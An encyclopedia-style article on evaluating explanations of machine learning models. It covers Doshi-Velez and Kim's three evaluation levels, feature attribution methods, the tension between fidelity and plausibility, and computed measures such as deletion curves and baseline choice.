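# Application-Grounded, Human-Grounded and Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explanations

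## Explanations of AI models and why they are hard to evaluate

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations of AI models with experts doing real work, human-grounded evaluation uses people doing simplified tasks, and functionally-grounded evaluation uses computation alone. The names come from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which argued that machine learning researchers had little agreement on what makes a model interpretable or how to measure it. In this field, an explanation is information for a person about why a model produced a particular output or how it behaves in general.

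A model is a function that a computer has fitted to past data. It takes in facts about a case (its features) and returns an output, such as a label or a score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that an online shop uses to score every card payment for fraud. Its model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and its scores run from 0 to 1000. The shop automatically accepts payments that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Most of the payments in between go to a human analyst, who sees the addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection and the history of the card. The analyst can accept the payment, reject it or, if the case is doubtful, pass it to a senior colleague.

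Suppose a payment gets a fraud score of 560. The analyst can't tell why from the number alone, so the shop adds an explanation: a panel showing the six features that moved the score most, in red if they pushed it toward fraud and in green if they pushed it away.

Not every AI model needs an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of postal-code sorting, where people trust the machine because they have tested it thoroughly or because mistakes do little harm. They argue that explanations are needed when nobody can specify in advance everything the system should get right.

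### The main kinds of explanation

The panel is a post-hoc explanation, which means a separate method produces it after the model has been trained. Specifically, it is a feature attribution, which scores each input feature's contribution to the output. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods for computing these scores.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method makes many altered copies of the payment, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the copies most like the original most heavily. The weights in that formula are the explanation. The formula should reproduce the model's behaviour near this payment, but it should also contain few enough features for a person to read. Because these aims conflict, LIME looks for the formula that minimises the sum of a penalty for error and a penalty for complexity.

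SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, splits a score into parts that add up to it. Suppose the model's average score is 400, and this payment scores 560 because the buyer is on a new device and the delivery address does not match the card's. The expected score would be 420 if only the device were known and 440 if only the address were known. Most of the 160-point rise therefore comes from the combination, and each feature's credit depends on which one is added first. If the device is added first, it gets 20 points and the address gets 140. If the address is added first, it gets 40 points and the device gets 120. SHAP averages over all the orders, which gives the device 70 points and the address 90.

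A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender who rejects an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. In the payment example, the analyst might read that the score would have fallen below 500 if the address had matched.

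A saliency map, the image equivalent of a feature attribution, highlights the regions that counted most toward the output but doesn't show what the network does with them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of a dog photograph that yields nearly the same map as evidence for "Siberian husky" and as evidence for "transverse flute".

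Finally, some models are simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. Rudin points to a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes, yet predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use. Such a model is its own explanation, and Rudin recommends using models like it for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, also prefer readable models where feasible, but note in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that nobody knows how to build a large language model in that form.

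### Fidelity, comprehensibility and usefulness

The red and green panel can be good in three ways, none of which guarantees the others. Fidelity (also called faithfulness or correctness) is how accurately the panel reflects what the model does, such as whether the device and the address really drove the score. Comprehensibility is how well the analyst understands the panel, which shows in what the analyst can do with it, such as predict how the score would change if the address matched. Usefulness is whether the panel helps the analyst catch more fraud, block fewer honest customers or get through the queue faster. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) treats all three as the minimum for a good explanation.

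A faithful panel can be unreadable. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), who worked with the same shop, count 111 features that an explanation could draw on. A panel showing the exact contribution of each might be entirely accurate, but no analyst could get through it in the minute or so that a review takes. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about linear models with hundreds of weights, which nobody can take in as a whole even though anyone can inspect each weight.

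Conversely, a panel can be clear but false. If it were cut down to one line about the delivery address, every analyst would understand it. But the model might hardly use the address and instead use new devices, which tend to occur with mismatched addresses. Checking that an explanation reproduces the model's outputs may not catch this error. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which built a linear approximation of COMPAS that depended on race and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, an approximation can match many of the predictions by using race even if the original model never does.

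An explanation can help people make better decisions even when it is false, so better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a text classifier with a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. The heat map reflects nothing of how the classifier works, yet people make better decisions with it because the highlighted punctuation makes them doubt the wrong answers. In the fraud version, the panel lists sensible features beside good scores and the seconds digits of the timestamp beside bad ones. The case is extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how convincing an explanation looks and how often the model is right will have some of this effect.

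A panel can also be true and clear without helping. The analyst, who has already seen both addresses at the top of the screen, reads that they do not match and makes the same decision a few seconds later. Something like this may happen in practice. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the professional analysts they tested decided no better with explanations than with the score alone, though they rated the information more highly when it included explanations.

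That higher rating reflects satisfaction, which is how good users say an explanation is. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) ties satisfaction to users' feeling that they understand the system. People can feel this when they don't understand it, and a rating scale measures only the feeling. An analyst could give the one-line panel about the address five out of five without understanding the system.

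*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. An explanation that cites a new device and a mismatched address convinces a fraud analyst because these are usual signs of fraud, however the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that plausibility without faithfulness may be the worst combination when, for example, a judge relies on an explanation of a defendant's risk score.

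Rewarding plausibility also penalises the most useful explanations. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes how a faithful explanation of a model that behaves oddly looks odd too, and so scores badly. Ribeiro and colleagues studied such a model, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was absurd as an account of how the two subjects differ, but very valuable as an account of the classifier, because it exposed a fault that the accuracy figure had hidden.

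### Why there is no answer key

The shop can test the fraud model itself by waiting to see whether the card's real owner disputes the charge, which gives a fair idea of whether the payment was fraudulent. But no later event shows why the model gave this payment a score of 560.

Evaluators cannot rely on people to supply the correct explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that humans cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. People can judge only its plausibility, meaning whether it looks convincing. Rudin similarly argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the model, so one could discard the model and keep the explanation.

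Because the forest is a computer program, an engineer with access to it can trace the payment's path through every tree. That trace is in a sense the full answer, but the analyst could not read it and needs a shorter account. Every short account leaves something out, so the trace does not determine which one best represents it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn" and that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness instead.

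Without an answer key, it is hard to tell which method is right when two disagree. Jesus and colleagues compared the six features that each of three methods picked for the same payments. SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method specific to tree-based models, agreed on 53% of them, LIME and SHAP on 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter on only 23.5%. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, ran four methods on one prediction of diabetes. The patient's body mass index counted against the diagnosis according to SHAP, but in favour of it according to another method, Integrated Gradients. These disagreements may not all be errors, since methods can define a contribution differently. Two explanations can also name different things and both be true. In the payment example, a matching address would have brought the score below 500, and so would a familiar device.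 An answer key with one correct entry would mark one of these counterfactuals wrong.

Researchers have tried substitutes for a known correct explanation. For a model that finds tumours in X-rays, one can ask doctors to outline the tumour and check whether the model's saliency map covers the same area. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) objects that a mismatch may come from a bad model rather than a bad explanation, in which case the mismatch is the interesting finding. The outline marks where a doctor would look, but the model may have used something else.

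Another substitute is to explain a linear model and treat its coefficients as the ground truth. Rawal and colleagues find this too coarse, at least with the usual scoring rules, which check whether the explanation puts the features in the right order with the right signs. For example, one two-feature model might have coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, and another 0.99 and 0.01. The first coefficient is a little over twice the second in one model and 99 times the second in the other, yet a given explanation gets the same score for both. The coefficients also stay the same for every case, whereas an explanation of a single output should be able to vary from case to case.

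The remaining option is to use proxies, which are easier measures that stand in for the one that matters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that proxies for faithfulness rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions vary across tasks and models. It describes the problem as still open.

### Knowing it when you see it

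Doshi-Velez and Kim objected to two habits that researchers had adopted instead of testing interpretability. Some showed that their system was useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and inferred that it must be somehow interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists or linear models with few features, and competed to build the most accurate model within that class. They wrote that both habits relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

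They saw some merit in this approach, since the models in question looked reasonable to human beings, who are the right people to ask. But they complained that it leaves too many questions unanswered. Are all the models in an "interpretable" class equally interpretable? How should one compare a model that uses few features with a model that uses few typical examples? Does a fraud analyst with a minute to spare need the same kind of explanation as a scientist with a week? The classes could also be too broad. One that they cite is gradient boosted trees, which add up the results of many decision trees, much like the forest that the fraud analyst cannot read.

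Later evidence supports the complaint. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* reports an experiment in which people who could see the internals of a simple linear model became worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of attention, the weights inside a language model that govern how much it draws on each word. Researchers had treated these weights as inherently interpretable until others tested them and found reason to doubt that they were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think an "inherently interpretable" model should have to pass the same tests as any post-hoc method.

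Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanations, a small group that may have been favourably disposed towards them. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, used by 70.6% of respondents across 16 techniques. In choosing a method, 52.9% were guided by ease of implementation or good documentation, and 29.4% by rigorous research backing. Asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.

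## The three levels of evaluation and how they were defined

### Incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human or present it in understandable terms. They value it mainly as a way to check for other qualities people want in a machine learning system, such as safety, fairness, privacy and reliability. Once researchers have formalised one of these qualities, they can test for it directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that work on fairness and privacy flourished this way without needing explanations. For qualities that nobody has formalised, the fallback is to have a person read the system's reasons and judge whether they are sound.

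They use "incompleteness" for what the formal statement of a problem leaves out, and they distinguish it from uncertainty, which shows up as variance of a known size. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, and the online shop can work out how often a payment that scores 560 turns out to be fraudulent. Incompleteness leads to bias of an unknown size. If the shop wants to treat customers from every district fairly but never built this into the model, error bars on the score will not reveal the omission.

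Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five scenarios in which incompleteness creates a need for explanation. A scientist wants knowledge from a model but cannot fully specify what would count as knowledge. The makers of a self-driving car cannot list every situation in which it might fail. A lender wants fair decisions, but fairness may be too abstract to program, or the data may contain a bias that nobody thought of. Engineers may optimise a clinical system for a proxy goal such as lower cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. Finally, two aims such as privacy and accurate prediction may conflict, so someone has to weigh them case by case even when each is exactly defined.

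### The three levels

A general request for interpretability gives an evaluator nothing to measure. In *Why Interpretability*, a 2016 workshop talk, Doshi-Velez compared it to asking for "good predictions". Asking for good predictions is reasonable, but no one can test for them until someone specifies a criterion, such as high average accuracy.

Doshi-Velez and Kim base the three levels on a rule from ordinary machine learning: the test should match the claim. A researcher who claims to have built a strong game-playing program should have it play a strong human, and one who claims to have found a better general learning method should try it on many standard data sets. Similarly, a claim that an explanation helps doctors needs a test with doctors, while a claim to have found a better way of shortening rule lists can be tested with a computed measure.

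| Level | Who takes part | Task | When Doshi-Velez and Kim think it suitable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application-grounded | Domain experts | The real task, or a simpler or partial version of it | The researcher has a concrete application in mind |
| Human-grounded | Any people, often lay participants | A simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one | Experts are hard to recruit, or the question is a general one |
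| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A formal measure used as a proxy | Someone has already validated the measure with people, the method is immature, or experiments on people would be unethical |

At the application-grounded level, the evaluator measures how well people do the actual task, such as whether they find more errors, discover new facts or discriminate less. If a system offers homework hints, the evaluator checks whether students do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the results strong evidence because the experiment directly tests what the system is for, but they warn that such experiments take a lot of time and careful design.

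They also say that an important baseline is how well explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task. In the fraud case, a senior analyst could write a short note on each payment, and other analysts could work with either the notes or the computed panel. If the notes helped and the panel did not, the problem would be the panel. If neither helped, it might be that no explanation could help much with the task. Comparing the panel with the score alone, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did, cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

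Human-grounded experiments cost less and can draw on many more participants. They suit general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best when they have very little time. Since there is no real work to succeed at, the difficulty is deciding what to measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks:

- In a binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one.
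- In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
- In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

The forced choice is the weakest of these tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it as a quantitative check that an explanation looks right, so it mostly measures plausibility. The two simulation tasks have right answers, which the evaluator can get by running the model.

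Functionally-grounded evaluation avoids the expense of experiments on people and the ethical approval they require. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate for a type of model, or a measure of simplicity, that researchers have already validated with people. For example, a researcher may report more accurate decision trees as progress if experiments have shown that people can interpret such trees, or a sparser model (one that uses fewer features) if experiments have shown that sparseness helps. Without those experiments, the score shows only how well a method meets a definition. The same is true when a researcher relies on the exceptions for immature methods and unethical experiments.

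### How the levels were meant to inform each other

Doshi-Velez and Kim intended researchers to move between the levels, and they pose three questions whose answers would link them. Which formal measures are good proxies for which real applications? What must a simplified task include to keep the essence of the real one? And which features of an explanation, as tested on people, should a formal measure capture?

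To answer these questions, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large matrix. Each row is a real task, each column is a method of explanation, and each cell records how well people did that task with that method. One cell might hold the result for doctors who used a decision tree less than four levels deep to identify pneumonia in American patients under 30.

An analyst would then factorise the matrix, which means looking for a few hidden factors that reproduce most of its entries. Each task gets a number for how much it depends on each factor, and each method gets a number for how much of that factor it supplies. The predicted entry for task *t* and method *m* is the sum of the products:

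entry(*t*, *m*) ≈ a₁(*t*) × b₁(*m*) + a₂(*t*) × b₂(*m*) + …

Online shops use the same technique to recommend films to customers who have rated only a few. Suppose, for illustration, that there is only one factor. Feature panels raise the share of correct decisions by 6 percentage points in fraud review and by 3 in loan review. Rule lists raise it by 4 points in fraud review, and nobody has tried them in loan review. Loan review gained half as much as fraud review from the panels, so its predicted gain from the rules is also half as much, or 2 points. With enough cells filled in, a hospital could choose a promising method for a new task without testing every method on its own doctors.

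The factors come out of the calculation as unlabelled numbers, so someone has to guess what they mean and check the guess. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer some hypotheses. For tasks, they suggest four factors:

- whether the user needs to understand the model in general (global) or a single output (local)
- which part of the problem is incomplete, and how badly
- how much time the user has
- how much expertise the user has, and of what kind

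Spotting medical errors at the bedside and moderating posts on social media both involve a quick decision about a single case, so they might need similar explanations. A scientist studying a large genetic data set, by contrast, has a general question and perhaps days to spend on it.

The hypotheses about methods concern cognitive chunks, the basic units in which a person takes in an explanation. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, illustrate the idea with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are hard to remember as nine letters but easy as CIA, FBI and NSA. In an explanation, a chunk could be a raw feature, a broader concept such as "neurological disorder", or a typical example. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the form and number of the chunks matter, as does whether they are organised by rules or hierarchies so that a reader can take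 in a few at a time. They also include how the chunks combine (for instance, whether their effects simply add up) and how the explanation expresses uncertainty. Expertise links the two sets of hypotheses, because a clinician already has chunks that a lay reader lacks.

Lage and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, tested part of this. The explanations were decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, and the researchers wrote them by hand to control their form. Participants used the rules to work out which foods or medicines would suit various aliens, a subject nobody knew beforehand. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed attentive. Each extra chunk added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each extra line added about 1 second. Repeating a term in several rules had no significant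 effect. Surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the explanation left a concept implicit in longer rules than when it defined and named the concept separately.

This is the kind of validation that the functionally-grounded level calls for. Designers of methods that produce decision sets now have grounds for reducing the number of new concepts before reducing repeated terms. But none of these variations significantly changed how often people were right. Lage and colleagues think this is because they asked participants to be accurate first and fast second, so any difficulty showed up as extra time. The study also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which may have hidden effects on accuracy. It therefore supports using the number of chunks as a proxy for reading time, at least for decision sets, but leaves open whether it is a proxy for correct understanding.

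Nobody appears to have built the full matrix. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, described it as a project still to be done and proposed starting from the factors instead. A designer would first ask users what kind of explanation they need, then either build a method that supplies it or show that this is impossible. Chemists, for example, might specify explanations in a query language they already use to describe molecules.

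Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, came closer to the matrix. They drew a chart with eight groups of methods at the top, broad uses such as debugging and scientific discovery at the bottom, and a cloud in between, because few connections between methods and uses had been established. They suggested establishing these connections one narrow use at a time. For example, "debugging" is too broad to test, but researchers can test whether an explanation reveals that a model recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them.

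Cost is probably the main obstacle, since every pairing of method and task needs an experiment in a real application. Respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues named 40 distinct methods, and testing each on just ten tasks would take 400 experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim foresaw the expense and proposed shared repositories of problems, each linked to experts who had agreed to take part. They also proposed cheaper human-grounded experiments to test the factors one by one.

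### Studies that fit the levels badly

Moving from application-grounded to human-grounded evaluation usually changes both the people and the task. If an explanation helps lay participants with a simplified task but does not help professionals at work, either change could be the cause. A researcher would have to change one at a time to separate them, but the experiments that do this fit the classification least well.

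Doshi-Velez and Kim's definitions overlap when experts do a simplified task. They list experts on a "simpler or partial task" under application-grounded evaluation, noting that a shorter experiment makes experts easier to recruit. But they define human-grounded evaluation by its simplified task, which they say lay people can do, without excluding experts. A doctor who diagnoses from a one-page summary could therefore fall under either heading. The case for calling the study application-grounded is stronger the closer the summary is to what the doctor would see at work. A doctor who sorts cartoon aliens is doing a human-grounded task, because the task is unrelated to medical work.

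Lay people can also be the real users. The students in the homework example are not experts, but the hints are for them. The same is true of a loan applicant who receives an explanation of a refusal. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recruited online crowd workers who owned financial assets to give their views on an AI tool for personal investment. Crowd workers often serve as cheap substitutes for experts, but these were the tool's intended users. "Domain expert" in the definition is therefore best read as "intended user", who in many applications is an expert.

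Evaluation with simulated users is harder to assign to one of the three levels. Chen and colleagues propose replacing the user with a program on a version of the real task. In the tennis example, researchers would train some models to rely on the player and others not to, compute how much each explanation highlights the player, and check whether they can identify the faulty models from this number. As in functionally-grounded evaluation, no people take part, but researchers measure success at a specific task.

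The levels also do not specify what the evaluator should measure. An experiment with fraud analysts doing their real work is application-grounded whether the evaluator measures how much fraud they catch or asks how much they like the explanation panel, but only the fraud measurement shows whether the panel helps.

### Revised classifications

Several later schemes address these problems, but some lose distinctions that the original makes. The simplest have only two categories. *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) describes two such schemes. Bibal and Frénay separate heuristic-based from user-based evaluation, and Vilone and Longo separate objective from human-centred evaluation. Both schemes put every study with people in one category. This removes the awkward boundary between application-grounded and human-grounded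 evaluation, but it also removes the distinction between studies with experts, such as fraud analysts, and studies with lay people.

Evaluation measures can also be divided by what participants are asked to provide. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) class reports of satisfaction, trust or understanding as subjective measures, and correct answers, completion times and observed behaviour as objective ones. The two kinds of measure can contradict each other. This split distinguishes the two experiments with fraud analysts, which the levels cannot do. It works best as an addition to the levels, because it does not separate toy tasks from real ones. The term "objective" can mislead, because Vilone and Longo use it for evaluations in which no people take part. They would therefore count a quiz with right and wrong answers as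 human-centred, while psychologists would call it objective.

Speith and Langer classify tests by the step that they examine. An explanation supplies information, the information should produce understanding, and understanding should help to satisfy what they call desiderata, the things people wanted from the system in the first place. They cross these steps with the division between tests with and without people, and give examples from the literature:

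| What the test examines | Without people | With people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanatory information | Fidelity, sensitivity to changes in the input | Ratings of the explanation, comparisons between explanations |
| Understanding | Size of the model | Prediction tasks, quizzes, interviews, ratings of one's own understanding |
| Desiderata | None found | Trust, debugging, joint performance of person and machine |

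The scheme helps to locate a failure. If fraud analysts catch no more fraud with the panel than without it, the panel may be inaccurate, the analysts may have misunderstood it, or they may have understood it but had no use for it. Measuring only the fraud caught cannot distinguish between these causes. Even a good result can mislead, because an explanation may raise trust merely by making an output look justified, as Speith and Langer point out. The original levels are better at showing how far a result generalises, because they record whether the participants and the task were the real ones.

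Some evaluation methods may fit the empty cell in the table. Speith and Langer filled the table from one earlier review and describe their examples as unrepresentative. The simulated search for faulty models that Chen and colleagues propose might belong in the empty cell, since it measures debugging success without involving people.

Other researchers have listed what makes an explanation good. Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties, which Sokol and Vogt summarise, fall into three groups:

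- The content of an explanation has correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity.
- Its presentation has compactness, compositionality and confidence.
- Its fit with the recipient involves context, coherence and controllability.

Correctness here means fidelity, and coherence means agreement with what the recipient already believes. The list makes it harder to call an explanation "good" without saying in what respect. Its properties can also be measured at different levels. For example, an evaluator could measure compactness by counting features or by asking analysts whether the panel overwhelms them. But the list does not show which properties matter for a given job, and some can conflict, as correctness and coherence did with the newsgroup classifier.

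Liao and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, asked 35 researchers and practitioners in the field and 32 crowd workers with financial assets to rate how much twelve properties of an explanation matter. Participants rated each property from 1 to 5 for up to six uses, such as supporting a decision or auditing a model. Faithfulness had the highest overall rating, at 4.31, with 4.66 for auditing and 4.10 for getting to know what a system can do. Ease of understanding was rated lower for auditing (3.60) than for getting to know a system (4.24).

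These findings bear on the hypothesis that different applications can share the same needs. The experts' ratings depended on the use but not significantly on the application, which ranged from medical diagnosis to hiring, as expected if the use is one of the hidden factors. But there were only about seven experts per application, so the study could easily have missed a difference between applications. The ratings are also opinions about what would help, not the observed results that the proposed matrix would record. The experts' opinions can't simply stand in for the users' either, since experts rated tailoring an explanation to the individual 3.14 on average, while crowd workers rated it 3.88.

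Liao and colleagues keep the three levels and use the ratings to choose what a test that is easier to run should measure. When an explanation supports a decision, for instance, users need to know when the model's prediction is uncertain. Forward simulation does not test this, because someone can predict an output correctly without knowing how reliable it is. Liao and colleagues suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain.

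Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers still treat formal measures and experiments with people separately, and optimise measures that nobody has connected to any practical benefit. They propose task-grounded objective evaluation, in which researchers validate an automated measure as a proxy for how well people perform one specific task. They would test for each task whether a property such as stability helps. The shop, for example, could produce some panels that stay stable when a payment changes slightly and others that do not, and compare the decisions analysts make with each. If analysts decided better with the stable panels, the shop could use the stability score to screen new methods for fraud review. Moshkovitz and colleagues see this as a cheaper complement to experiments with people, which it cannot fully replace.

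The idea has precedents. Doshi-Velez and Kim already wanted formal measures validated with people, and Chen and colleagues recommended checking whether measures correlate with success at the intended use. The newer proposal sets a stricter standard of validation. Doshi-Velez and Kim would accept a measure, such as the number of chunks in a decision set, if human-grounded experiments had validated it. Under task-grounded evaluation, the fact that people read explanations about aliens faster when the explanations have fewer chunks would not justify using that measure in fraud review.

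The stricter standard makes a proxy more trustworthy, but it requires a new study with people for each new task, and proxies are meant to avoid such studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim's framework may reduce this need, because a measure validated on one task should work for another that shares the factors that matter. However, most of those factors are still hypotheses.

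## Computed measures with no people involved

A functionally-grounded measure needs only a model, some data and an explanation, so a computer can score thousands of explanations in the time it takes to brief one human participant. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 papers that had introduced such measures and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Most of the work has focused on fidelity. Researchers have no known correct explanation to compare against, so they test for results that should follow if an explanation is faithful, and they have proposed many such tests.

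In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's output for input x, and φᵢ is the score a feature attribution gives to feature i.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

Some explanations are small models in their own right, such as a short decision tree that imitates the shop's forest. To check such a surrogate, g, an evaluator runs it and the model on the same n inputs and counts the matches:

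fidelity = (number of inputs where g(x) = f(x)) ÷ n

A score of 1 means the surrogate and the original model always give the same output. If the output is a number, the evaluator can use the average squared difference instead, where 0 is a perfect match. LIME's linear formula is also a surrogate, but only for the region around a single case.

A surrogate can score high without explaining anything. The shop's system automatically accepts 82.1% of payments, so a surrogate that accepted every payment would agree with it 82.1% of the time. The score also depends on the inputs, so a tree that matches the forest on ordinary payments may fail on the unusual ones that analysts see. Two models can also produce the same outputs for different reasons, as with ProPublica's approximation of COMPAS.

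Precision and coverage together measure how well a single rule agrees with a model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) describes Anchors, a method that explains an output by a short list of words that were enough to produce it. This rule's precision is the share of texts containing those words that get the same output, and its coverage is the share of all texts that contain them. Adding a word usually raises precision but can only lower coverage, so Anchors looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach a set precision.

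### Deletion and insertion curves

In a deletion test, the evaluator removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each removal until none are left. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall early.

Consider this model:

f = 0.1 + 0.5A + 0.2B + 0.1AB

It also receives a third feature, C, which does not affect the output. When A, B and C are all 1, the output is 0.9. Deleting a feature here means setting it to 0.

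| Order of deletion | Output after one | After two | After three | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

A lower mean is better, so the first ranking is better by 0.37, as it should be. For insertion, the evaluator instead starts with every feature at 0 and restores them in order of rank, and a higher mean is better. The order A, B, C gives 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 (mean 0.80), while C, B, A gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 (mean 0.43).

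A simpler test in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses only the top and bottom features in the ranking. The score is the share of inputs for which changing the top feature moves the output more than changing the bottom one. An explanation can get a perfect score even if all the features in between are in the wrong order.

Deletion and insertion take no account of the size of the scores. An attribution of 0.55 to A, 0.25 to B and 0 to C gets the same result as one of 0.9, 0.01 and 0, although the latter makes B look almost irrelevant. Infidelity, a measure from Yeh and colleagues, does use the sizes. As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set it out, the evaluator subtracts a random amount I from the input and compares the drop in output that the attribution predicts with the actual drop:

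infidelity = average of (Σ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

A lower score is better. Deleting A alone lowers the output by 0.6. The attribution with 0.55 for A is off by 0.05, a squared error of 0.0025, while the one with 0.9 is off by 0.3, a squared error of 0.09. No attribution of this kind can be exact in every case, because A adds 0.6 to the output when B is present and only 0.5 when B is absent.

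### The choice of baseline

The model needs a value for every feature, so an evaluator can't delete a feature and must replace its value instead. The replacement value is called the baseline, and the results depend on it. With a baseline of 0.5 instead of 0, the order A, B, C gives 0.6, 0.475 and 0.475 (mean 0.52), and C, B, A gives 0.9, 0.75 and 0.475 (mean 0.71). The gap between the means falls from 0.37 to 0.19, although the model and the two rankings are the same.

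A different baseline can reverse the result. Suppose the evaluator replaces each feature with its average in the data, which is 0.9 for A and 0 for B. Replacing A now lowers the output only from 0.9 to 0.84, while replacing B lowers it to 0.6. The order B, A, C therefore scores better than A, B, C (0.57 against 0.65, where lower is better). With zeros as the baseline, A, B, C scored better (0.17 against 0.27).

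In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods for an image classifier, using 11 baselines such as black, blur-like local averages and random noise. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline. They also proved that the best method depends on the baseline even for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its features. Setting a feature to 0 removes its weight times its value from the output, so the best methods rank features by that product. Adding noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, regardless of the feature's value, so the best methods use the weight alone.

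Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Suppose A and B were always equal in the three-feature model's training data. Deleting A alone then creates a combination absent from that data. The model's output of 0.3 for that combination is an arbitrary result of training, and an equally accurate model might have given 0.8. A sharp fall in the output may therefore mean that the feature mattered, or only that the input was unlike the training data.

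Picard and colleagues measured this strangeness by the distance, in the network's internal representation, from each altered image to the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, because insertion begins with an image that is all baseline. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. The insertion rankings were much more stable across baselines, but Picard and colleagues attribute this to the strange starting image, because the methods that do best are those that take the fewest steps to turn it back into something the network recognises.

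None of the usual baselines both removed information well and kept the image close to the training data. Filling the gap realistically with a generative model doesn't solve the problem. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful explanation ranks the snow first, the evaluator deletes it, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead computed an image that produces zero activity just before the network's final layer. This baseline gave a better trade-off, but it is different for every network.

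### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations simply select a set of features, R, without ranking them. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures for such selections, originally for words in a text:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A faithful selection should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the output, and a sufficiency score near zero, because the selected features alone produce nearly the same output. In the three-feature model with a baseline of 0, selecting A gives a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.3. Selecting either A and B or all three features gives 0.8 and 0. An explanation that highlights the whole input thus gets the best possible scores on both measures, so comparisons are fair only between selections of the same size.

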